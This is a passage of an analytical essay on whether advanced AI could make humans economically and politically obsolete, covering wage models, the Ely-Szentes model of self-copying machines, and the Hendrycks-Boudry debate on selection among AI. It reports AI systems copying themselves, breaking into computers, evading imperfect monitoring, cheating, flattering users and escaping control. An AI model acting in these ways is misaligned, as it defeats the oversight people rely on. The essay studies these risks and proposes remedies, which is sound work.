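In software development, a human bottleneck already limits the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

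Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits, the bundles of changes that programmers record as they work. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review code and launch products. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means that neither is much use without the other. In a simple one-step process with equal weights, an elasticity that low would limit the gain from unlimited free code to 26%. (The study's own model has several stages, so the closeness to 30% is a coincidence.)

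A further bottleneck appeared after release. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after their release did not increase in any of them. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users were slow to find them. They also had only indirect measures of quality and no data on software that companies build for internal use.

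These results are good evidence that faster work on one task does not translate directly into more finished products. They are weaker evidence that people will stay necessary, because the elasticity describes a process in which people do the later stages. If AI learned to review and release software reliably, those stages would no longer limit output. Restrepo's model predicts that such bottlenecks raise the value of human work until machines take over the tasks involved.

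### What comparative advantage guarantees

People often use comparative advantage to argue that humans will always have jobs. Suppose a machine can translate 100 pages or draw 100 diagrams in an hour, while a person can translate 10 pages or draw one diagram. The machine is better at both. But in the time each takes to draw a diagram, the person could translate 10 pages and the machine only one, so total output is highest if the person translates.

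The principle is correct, but it doesn't determine the wage. If the machine rents for 50 cents an hour, competition pushes the price of a translated page down to half a cent, and the person earns 5 cents an hour. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues, as its main reply to the optimists, that a job always exists for someone willing to accept a low enough wage, but that wage might not buy enough food to live on.

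People also have to prefer the job to their alternatives. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) derives a condition for this. In the simplest version, firms employ a person only if that person's productivity relative to a machine, at the person's best task, exceeds *w*/*r*, where *w* is the lowest wage the person would accept and *r* is the cost of running the machine. The translator is a tenth as productive as the machine, so firms will employ the translator only if he or she would accept less than 5 cents an hour.

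### When wages could fall below subsistence

Five cents an hour might be a good wage if food cost almost nothing. In Restrepo's model, goods become cheap relative to human work because compute can produce all of them and nothing else is scarce. The danger to living standards comes from things that compute cannot produce more of.

Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, start with an economy that combines capital with labour, where labour is the sum of human and machine workers. An extra machine worker lowers wages at first, and the existing owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose. If capital then grows in step with the machine workforce, wages can return to their earlier level, while the human share of income goes to zero. But if production also needs something that nobody can reproduce, such as land, real wages fall and the owners of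 that scarce resource receive the gains.

Workers can become worse off even when land plays no part in production, because they still need somewhere to live. If the owners of machines bid up the price of housing, workers' wages buy less space, even if they buy as many manufactured goods as before. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) calls this mechanism scarcity reallocation. When production in one sector becomes cheaper, people spend the money they save competing for whatever is still fixed in supply, such as good locations and energy connections.

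Epoch AI's essay describes the effect on wages with a formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land. Suppose their exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI workers count as labour. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 1000⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.5. Doubling productivity would cancel this loss. If the exponent for land were 0.3, the wage would fall to about an eighth, and productivity would have to rise eightfold to restore it.

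So for a time, technological progress could easily raise wages by more than growth in the number of AI workers lowers them. In his essay, Matthew Barnett expects that this may continue for many years after AGI, but not forever, because physical limits must eventually stop technological progress. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After progress stops, any further growth in the number of AI workers lowers wages.

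In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below what people need to survive, because the population shrinks, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. AI workers remove this limit, since they can keep multiplying at any wage that covers their own energy and hardware. If those cost less than feeding a person, wages can settle at a level too low for people to live on.

Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. These are personal estimates, not results of the formula. The long-run argument is fairly strong if AI can replace people almost completely, some essential resource is fixed, and machines cost less to sustain than people. The 20-year figure is harder to defend because it requires the number of AI workers to grow faster than both capital and technology at a time when invention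 would probably be very rapid.

Restrepo concedes that the proof about average wages fails when other resources are scarce, since workers in the zone without AI would have to compete for them with everyone else. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it did not, the combined income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that increase could go to landowners, and a tenant with only labour to sell could still starve.

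### Gradual and sudden replacement

A falling labour share could look very different within a single company. Imas and colleagues model when firms would replace people. In their model, productivity depends on how a team's skills fit together and how well its members coordinate.

In their example, a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in coding and writing, which penalises weakness in either skill. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8, as does a writer with the reverse scores. As a team, they average 5 in each skill, so their competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 in both skills would beat each of them alone but lose to the pair. Tests that compare AI with one person at a time can therefore overstate how close it is to replacing an organisation.

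AI can replace workers gradually or all at once. In one simulation, a firm employs people and AI together, and the AI coordinates almost as well as the best humans. As the AI's scores in coding and writing rise from 3 towards 3.4, the firm steadily cuts its human specialists from the equivalent of 4.58 to none. In another simulation, twelve human specialists start out employed, and AI's skills stay fixed at 4 while its coordination improves. All twelve keep their jobs until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, compared with 0.97 for the best human. Firms staffed only by AI then become cheaper than firms staffed only by people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

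Whether AI displaces human workers gradually or suddenly depends on whether people and AI are more productive together or apart. If mixed teams do best, each firm adjusts its mix of people and AI a little at a time. But if separate teams do best, all-human firms compete against all-AI firms, and a small improvement in AI can put every human firm out of business.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are theoretical scenarios, not forecasts. The evidence they review suggests that AI agents still coordinate poorly, since doubling the size of a team raises its output by only about 40% to 60%, and that effects on the labour market have so far been small overall but uneven. In the occupations most exposed to AI, studies find that junior employment has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, while senior employment has held steady or grown. If sudden replacement is possible, steady employment is a poor guide to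 how near it is, because the specialists in the second simulation would have seen no warning in their own job figures.

### Owners, consumers and voters

The labour share measures only income from work, and people can receive income in other ways. The economy described earlier has 99 units of compute, an output of 100 and total wages of 1. If 100 people live in it and own the compute equally, each receives 0.99 from ownership and 0.01 from work. If one person owns all the compute, that person receives 99.01 and everyone else receives 0.01. The labour share is 1% in both cases. It shows that almost no income comes from work, but not who receives the income or whether they could keep it, which depends on law and politics.

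Restrepo's model assumes that somebody buys whatever the machines produce, so it also doesn't settle whether the economy needs people as customers. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, explores what happens if nobody does. Each firm saves money by replacing its workers, but those workers were also other firms' customers. Suppose people spend 80% of their wage income and 20% of their capital income. If the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, consumer spending falls from 56% of output to 26%. In Chen's model, the pressure on profits then pushes firms to automate faster, and the labour share can collapse entirely unless new kinds of human work appear quickly enough or the government intervenes.

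Chen calls this a stress test and does not predict that it will happen. A slump is a real danger, but that danger does not give people permanent leverage over the economy. Firms could replace the missing spending with investment, buying chips and power stations from one another, and a government could tax capital and give the money to people who spend it.

As the labour share vanishes, workers can no longer back their votes with a credible threat to stop working, though this doesn't by itself take away anyone's vote. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". A strike by every worker would cut output by half in the economy with one unit of compute, and by 1% in the economy with 99.

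## How selection among machines could crowd out human consumption

In Restrepo's model, machines no longer need workers but still make things for people to use. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether that would last in a competitive economy where consumers own everything and want only to consume more. They prove that unless buyers can read the machines' software perfectly, the only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines and for people to consume nothing.

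This argument is the closest thing to a proof that obsolescence is an equilibrium, though its outcome is harsher than obsolescence, because people who consume nothing die. It assumes only small software errors and ordinary buying and selling, and it holds even if the machines are no smarter than people and don't want anything.

### An economy of hardware and electricity

The economy has two inputs, hardware (*H*) and electricity, and the supply of electricity is fixed at 1. Together they produce output, *F*(*H*, 1), which firms can turn into either consumption goods or new hardware. Hardware lasts one period, so people can consume only what remains after the economy has replaced it, *F*(*H*, 1) − *H*.

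Ely and Szentes work with a general production function and give no numbers. The table uses a simple function, 4*H*/(1 + *H*/100), as a numerical example.

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Beyond that, each machine gets so little electricity that an extra one adds less to output than it costs to replace. The economy produces the most with 300 machines, but that leaves nothing for people to consume.

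Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it, but the software determines what the machine makes. Software of type *h* first makes *h* new machines, loading a copy of itself onto each, and uses any remaining output for consumption goods. The efficient type has *h* = 1. With 100 machines in the economy, each machine produces 2 units of output, so one running the efficient type makes one replacement for itself and one unit of consumption goods for people.

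Occasionally, an error in copying the software creates a variant with a different *h*. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable, in the evolutionary sense, if no such variant can spread. A variant with *h* = 1.5 that received the same amount of electricity as other machines would have about 58 descendants after ten generations, compared with one for an efficient machine.

### What buyers can see

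If buyers can read the software exactly, they can pay a different price for each type, and these prices can stop the variant from spreading. If machines with *h* above 1 sell for nothing and all others sell for 1, the copies that the 1.5 variant makes are worthless to its owner. The variant also makes half a unit of consumption goods, but the electricity for this costs a full unit. Its owner is better off unplugging it, so the variant dies out.

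Transparency allows this outcome but doesn't guarantee it. Ely and Szentes point out that the efficient economy is also in equilibrium when every type of machine sells for 1. Firms then earn as much from making machines as from making consumption goods, so they run the variant as readily as any other machine, and it spreads.

If buyers cannot read the software at all, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same electricity, and any variant that makes more than one copy of itself multiplies. In the only stable equilibrium, shown in the last row of the table, each machine gets so little electricity that it can produce only one unit of output, so no variant can make more than one copy. Machines and electricity are free because nobody can use them to make anything a person wants.

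Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between. People cannot predict what a machine will do from its code, but they can measure its performance imperfectly. Before buying a machine, they see a reading of how many machines its maker produced, with an error of at most *a* in either direction. Ely and Szentes prove that these readings do not protect the efficient economy for any *a* above zero, however small.

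### Why small deviations get through

In the efficient economy every machine makes one copy, so all readings fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Buyers attribute differences within that range to measurement error and pay the same price for every machine in it. If a reading is above 1 + *a*, buyers know something is wrong. The proof takes the worst case for the variant, in which they then scrap every copy it has made.

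Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. A variant that makes *h* copies stays within the normal range with probability *G*(1 + *a* − *h*), so its numbers grow in each generation by a factor of at least

*h* · *G*(1 + *a* − *h*).

At *h* = 1 this factor is 1. Raising *h* slightly produces more copies but also increases the risk of detection. The slope of the formula at *h* = 1 is 1 − *g*(*a*), where *g*(*a*) is the probability density of the error at the top of its range. If the density falls continuously to zero there, the slope is 1, and the first small surplus of copies adds almost no risk of detection. A reading can expose a variant that makes 1.001 copies only if the error is close to its maximum, and errors that large are very rare. Some variants with *h* just above 1 must therefore outgrow the efficient machine.

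The theorem does not include a speed, but one is easy to work out for a particular kind of error. The calculations from here to the end of the next part are additions to Ely and Szentes's paper. They use a triangular distribution, in which an error of zero is the most likely and the density falls in a straight line to nothing at −*a* and *a*. A variant with a surplus of *d* copies then grows by a factor of at least

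(1 + *d*)(1 − *d*²/2*a*²).

The best surplus is roughly *a*², and it brings a gain of about *a*²/2 per generation.

| Largest error (*a*) | Best surplus of copies | Gain per generation | Generations to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 140 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 14,000 |

Making the readings ten times as precise slows the variant a hundredfold but never stops it. With errors of up to 0.1, a variant would need nearly 1,900 generations to grow from one machine in a million to one in a hundred. That is about five years if machines copy themselves daily, and nearly 1,900 years if they do so once a year. The variant would spread faster if buyers scrapped only some of the suspicious machines.

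The result depends heavily on how the error is distributed. If every error between −*a* and *a* is equally likely, the density is still 1/(2*a*) at the edge, which is 5 when *a* is 0.1. Buyers then catch a variant with a 1% surplus 5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96. For any *a* below 0.5, the growth factor never exceeds 1, whatever the surplus, so the proof fails. If buyers scrapped every machine with an out-of-range reading, the efficient economy would be safe from variants that make too many copies.

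So the theorem needs the density to be continuous even at the edge of the range. This assumption is reasonable, because large measurement errors are usually rarer than small ones, but it means the result doesn't hold for every imperfect way of monitoring machines.

### How little it would take to stop the drift

Because the variant's advantage is tiny, the other assumptions matter. One is that every machine runs an unaltered copy of its maker's software. Owners could instead keep a master copy of the efficient software and reinstall it on a random sample of new machines. When *a* is 0.1, reinstalling it on one machine in 200 would remove 0.5% of a variant's descendants in each generation, slightly more than the best variant gains. When *a* is 0.01, one in 20,000 would be enough. Owners wouldn't need to know which machines were faulty, but they would still have to scrap those with out-of-range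 readings and protect the master copy from tampering.

Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that people cannot modify the software. Today a new server comes without its designer's software, and its owner chooses what to install. The assumption would be more realistic in an economy where AI systems ran the factories, installed the software and carried out the checks.

AI systems might also design their successors instead of copying themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies how the traits of AI systems would then depend on how well earlier systems designed and spread their descendants. Design could speed up the drift, since a system could deliberately increase its successors' output of machines. Design could also stop the drift if the systems aimed to preserve the original specification and checked for errors.

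Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. A surplus of 1% is too small to detect in one reading with an error of up to 0.1. Averaging 10,000 readings from machines with the same ancestor would typically reduce the error to about 0.0004, roughly 1/25 of the surplus, but buyers would need to know which machines were related. Rana and Singh (2026) propose something similar for a different class of risky systems in their letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They want developers to record each system's lineage and sign every variant so that they can later revoke it.

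A government could break the feedback loop by banning machines from loading their own software. This would work even if inspectors couldn't tell which types make too many machines, whereas a ban on those types would not.

The assumption about owners is the hardest to accept. Consumers in the model own the firms and the electricity, but they only spend their income and don't vote, complain or organise as their consumption falls. Yet the fall would probably be gradual and visible. If a variant with a 1% surplus replaced all 100 efficient machines and owners threw the surplus away, people would consume 99 units instead of 100. Reaching zero would take a long series of such replacements, each by a variant that made slightly more machines than the last. Ely and Szentes prove which equilibria are stable but do not trace the path between them. The owners would notice at some point along that path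 that they were getting poorer while the number of new machines kept rising, even if they couldn't tell which machines were causing this.

The owners might still fail to act. A single firm that replaced its software would bear the whole cost and barely affect the total, so the owners would face the same problem as the two rival firms that hand over their decisions to AI. But those rivals had something to gain from handing over. In the economy with zero consumption, firms earn nothing by running their machines and would lose nothing by shutting them down. The outcome persists because the only machines for sale can make nothing but more machines. Nobody has an interest in defending it, so any authority that could shut down the machines and reinstall the old software would meet no opposition from the owners.

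Ely and Szentes show that prices alone cannot keep self-copying machines working for people when buyers see the machines' behaviour imperfectly. This is surprising because economists normally expect competition to eliminate waste. The result doesn't imply that people who could reinstall software, pool their measurements or pass laws would end up with nothing.

### Whether selection already acts on AI

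In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues for taking selection among AI systems seriously even though they don't yet build their own hardware and fill it with copies of themselves. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes or living things.

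Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies build many systems for different purposes. Developers base new models on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse data and designs that worked before. Customers adopt some systems far more widely than others.

Hendrycks expects the successful systems to be selfish, meaning that their behavior helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes make more money, and other firms will copy it. People are also less likely to switch off a system that a company's daily operations depend on than one they can easily do without. Hendrycks sees the beginnings of this in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit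 rules that its makers could inspect. Developers have since given up that transparency for the better performance of systems that learn for themselves.

However, the three conditions of variation, resemblance and unequal success don't determine which traits win. Suppose 10 of 100 AI systems bend rules, and firms copy these 10% more often than the others. Their share rises from 10% to 10.9% in one generation. If customers also reject a fifth of the rule-benders, their share falls to 8.9% instead. All three conditions hold in both cases, but selection favours rule-bending in the first and honesty in the second.

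In their reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but compare its development to the domestication of animals. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. AI developers have similar control. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

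On this view, selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources. They don't think domesticated AI is necessarily safe either, because armies could breed lethal AI just as people have bred fighting dogs.

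Hendrycks could answer that competition forces developers to select for the wrong things. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Airlines that neglected safety lost customers and sometimes went bankrupt, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing exposed its lax security. Nuclear power also became safer, though critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

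These examples are good evidence that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. But a plane crash is obvious, and it kills the airline's own customers. Obsolescence would happen slowly, so buyers may not notice it, and much of the harm from replacing a worker or a human decision-maker falls on other people. Buyers therefore can't be relied on to select against these harms.

Ely and Szentes's model also shows that controlling reproduction isn't enough to keep machines producing for humans. Firms in the model choose which machines to buy and run, and they serve consumers who want goods, but they still end up breeding machines that produce none, because the trait that matters is too small to see. Boudry and Friederich accept that modern AI is opaque to its makers, but note that breeders managed for centuries without knowing genetics. They also mention that these methods often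 gave potato breeders poisonous varieties. Breeders can discard a poisonous variety once somebody falls ill, but a machine that makes 1% too many copies is harder to spot.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components and learning rules can evolve. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. In ecosystems, even very simple programs evolve to cheat, deceive and live off one another.

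Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with nobody choosing the winners. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of the parasites. Researchers keep such experiments inside a closed system, so the programs can't leave even though no human selects among them.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI development is moving from breeding towards an ecosystem, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the versions. Boudry disagrees because the versions that reproduce are largely those that do well on coding tests chosen by people. He seems right about this system, which is a breeding programme that runs mostly unattended. Whether it remains a breeding programme depends on who sets the tests.

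*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that had no bearing on whether people could control them. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive its makers and escape. Imperfect control would make matters worse, because any barrier to reproduction that sometimes fails favours the systems best able to get past it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The three researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete.

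Boudry points to chess programs, which developers have improved for decades and which now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, and getting better at that wouldn't help it copy itself to another computer, whereas an AI agent that writes software and manages servers has the relevant skills. Boudry may still be right more generally that ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate, but a variant can spread without any such desire, as the copying errors in Ely and Szentes's model do.

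Another dispute is over who counts as a breeder. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so thousands of users and companies now influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that every lineage will turn selfish. When some users select for systems that are addictive or good at evading filters, he attributes the harm to their intentions rather than to blind evolution.

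The domestication argument is a fair reply to the claim that AI will become selfish, but it offers little protection against obsolescence. Firms that select the cheapest and most capable systems could leave people with no necessary work even if the AI stayed perfectly obedient. In Restrepo's model, human work loses its economic importance although no machine escapes human control. Domestication does more to preserve human authority, because people who control which systems reproduce can still direct what the machines do, if they choose to.

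Boudry published a condensed version of his essay as a commentary in *PNAS* in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that developers of increasingly complex systems will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. Simple arithmetic supports them, since a system that fails disastrously once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If people then use it a million times a day, they should expect about one disaster a day.

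Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers and made unauthorised copies there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they could lead to the ecosystem scenario. These experiments are the best evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. For evolution to follow, the copies would also have to survive, buy or steal computing power, and pass on differences that affected how well they spread.

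In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry repeats that breeders have always selected by outward traits, and adds that a language model has nothing at stake when it appears to deceive someone. A gene for deceptive colouring in a moth becomes more common if the deception works, but a chatbot's future, he argues, doesn't depend on whether it fools a particular user. His argument holds for a single conversation but is less convincing for successive models. If customers prefer models that flatter them, and developers train the next model on those preferences, flattery becomes more common because it works.

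The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and in his earlier essay he thought it plausible that some would eventually escape anyway. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to find the escaped agents. As precedents, he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that biological viruses often become milder. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, and an AI that ran its own power stations and chip factories would not depend on people in that way.

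Rana and Singh say that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. Their proposed audit would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to it persist, what produces those changes, what favors some versions over others, and what the system can access, such as cloud servers or robots. The audit could place a system somewhere between the two scenarios. They don't report applying it to any existing system.

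### Traits that spread between agents

All these arguments are about traits that pass from one generation to the next. Traits can also pass between individuals that exist at the same time, which biologists call horizontal transmission. Bacteria swap genes this way, and companies copy features from their competitors' products. Boudry and Friederich think horizontal transmission may be especially common in AI, because some companies publish their models for others to build on.

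AI agents that work in teams could also pick up habits from one another. If one agent got credit for a task by cheating, its teammates might copy the trick. Cheating would then spread more like a contagion than like a trait under natural selection, because existing agents would change their behaviour. It could become common even if cheaters never multiplied faster than honest agents.

Boudry and Friederich expect less natural selection among AI systems because of horizontal transmission, in which traits spread between lineages and blur the lines of descent on which selection works. They may be right, but traits that spread this way can still do harm. A developer could test a model alone, find that it hardly ever cheats, and release it into a team where it soon picks up cheating from its teammates. So even successful selection for honesty in individual models may not produce honest teams.

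Contagion would also weaken the least demanding remedy for the drift in Ely and Szentes's economy, which is to reinstall the original software on one machine in 200. This works only if the restored machines keep their original behaviour. If they copied the machines around them, most would soon be making surplus machines again, and owners would have to restore whole groups at once or keep the machines from observing one another.

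Cheating that agents learned from one another would pass to the next generation of models only if developers carried it over, for example by training a new model on records of what the old agents did. This could happen by accident, since developers do train models on the output of earlier ones. But they also choose which records to use and can filter out the cheating they detect.

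## How states and culture could stop depending on people

Workers whom nobody needs can't win much by going on strike, but they can still vote, protest and choose what to watch. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these powers would weaken too. Their case has six claims:

1. People depend on large systems, such as economies, states and cultures, which mostly give them what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
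2. Two things keep the systems that way: deliberate human choices, such as votes and purchases, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse, since money can buy policy and policy can make money.
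6. If the systems drift far enough, people become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

### Choosing and being needed

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Control is explicit when people use it on purpose, as when voters remove a minister or shoppers boycott a brand. Implicit control can exist without anyone intending it. A government that wants tanks needs people who can build them, so it has a reason to feed and educate them even if it never holds an election. A clerk who finds an order outrageous can obstruct it by losing the file. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because no society has ever been without it.

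*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, starts its economic argument from the United States, where consumer spending was then about 70% of GDP and payments for labour about 60%. People therefore accounted for most of the demand and earned most of the income. If the labour share tends to zero, as in Restrepo's model, firms have less reason to make what people want, unless people have enough income from other sources. The paper also describes the labour share as stable for over a century, although the official data cited earlier show a recent fall.

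Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had already described a possible result, in which companies without people in mining, oil drilling and forestry sell raw materials to companies without people in other industries. If these companies could sustain and expand an economy on their own, humanity would have nothing to trade for their cooperation. Their waste and resource use could then kill people without anyone having planned it. Critch and Krueger mention social assistance and environmental protection as possible safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether the states that would have to provide these safeguards would still want to do so.

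### A government that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government cares only about its budget. It collects 100 a year in taxes on people's work if it polices them closely and teaches them little, and 120 if it grants them schooling and civil liberties. These rights also cost it 5 a year, because people use them to protest and expose corruption. The government still gains 15 a year by granting these rights, so it does.

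Now suppose AI does most of the work and the government lives on taxes from AI profits. People's work brings in only 10 a year, or 12 if they have the rights. The extra 2 is less than the 5 the rights cost, so the government would be better off without the rights.

Elections can reverse this result. If voters would remove a government that took away their rights, and ministers value staying in office at more than 3, the rights survive. So losing implicit control leaves people relying on explicit control alone, and the argument is incomplete without a reason why explicit control would also fail.

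Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians will increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Laws could become so intricate that citizens need an AI to read them, and anyone reviewing the AI's decisions would probably need more AI to do it. Elections would continue, but the winners would decide very little. This is possible, but ministers already rely on civil servants and sign laws that few of them have read. Voters who don't understand the building code can still tell whether a hospital got built. Complexity would take away voters' authority only if they could no longer judge the results, or if the AI systems stopped doing what ministers ask.

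In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said he expects competition between countries to constrain whichever party wins. Politicians would promise to keep humans in charge, then find the policy too costly to carry out. He also expects governments to restrict protest. A state can tolerate people blocking roads while most of them have jobs to go to, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of the population could do it full time. Wiblin noted that people would be more able to cause trouble than ever just as they were supposedly losing power. Duvenaud replied that they would lose that power through the government's crackdown.

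Until now, governments have needed human soldiers and police to carry out a crackdown. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated forces would refuse only the orders their makers designed them to refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began. This seems to me the most convincing part of the argument about states, because it doesn't depend on how voters behave or how taxes work.

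Even so, a dictator who commands a loyal robot army is not obsolete, so this route leads to a few powerful people and billions of powerless ones unless AI replaces the dictator too.

### The evidence from oil states

Some governments already rely on money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual example is a country that sells oil. Its rulers can keep taxes low and spend freely on supporters, so they depend less on everyone else. If governments serve their citizens because they need those citizens, oil money should make countries less democratic.

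*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that resource wealth does not make countries more authoritarian. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries over short periods, and oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that, of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource wealth rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

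Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that the 53 countries had no comparison group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. The long time span also hid oil's effect on democracy. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

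Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted a country as an oil producer only if it had at least $500 of oil income per person, the difference was fivefold.

The effect on a country's democracy score is less dramatic. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. These estimates call for some caution because they vary so much with the starting date. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and political freedom. But Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the wider literature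 and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

The effect appears at about the time governments began to receive the money, which supports the idea of implicit control. But Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the effect. They also note that in other studies oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. On this evidence, AI profits would help dictators stay in power but wouldn't necessarily bring down elected governments.

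Norway is only a partial test, however, because its government still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff the ministries and work on the oil platforms. Qatar is a closer comparison, because foreigners do most of the work there, and citizens live well but cannot vote out their ruler. But even Qatar needs human workers and police, whereas advanced AI could let a state replace its taxpayers, soldiers and officials together, which no oil state has been able to do.

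### How people got the vote

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the history of political rights, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they needed their people's taxes, labour and military service. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where they think the need to educate people and give them legal rights helped bring about democracy after two generations. Duvenaud calls liberal democracy an aberration that arose because free, educated citizens made countries more competitive.

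Some of the history fits the idea that states give the vote to people they need. Britain gave it to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war in which it had needed both. But New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without such a war. Switzerland needed women's work as much as its neighbours did, but didn't let women vote in federal elections until 1971. Prussia conscripted men for about a century before it gave them equal votes in elections to its own parliament. Being needed may have helped people bargain for the vote, but it didn't guarantee that they would get it or determine when.

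Another explanation is that rulers extended the vote because they feared revolution. Automated police would make revolutions harder too, so this offers little comfort. A better reason for hope is that keeping a right may be easier than winning it. Pensioners keep their votes after they stop working, and politicians court them because there are so many of them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have a stake in how the country treats the old. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose those allies.

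### Culture without human hosts

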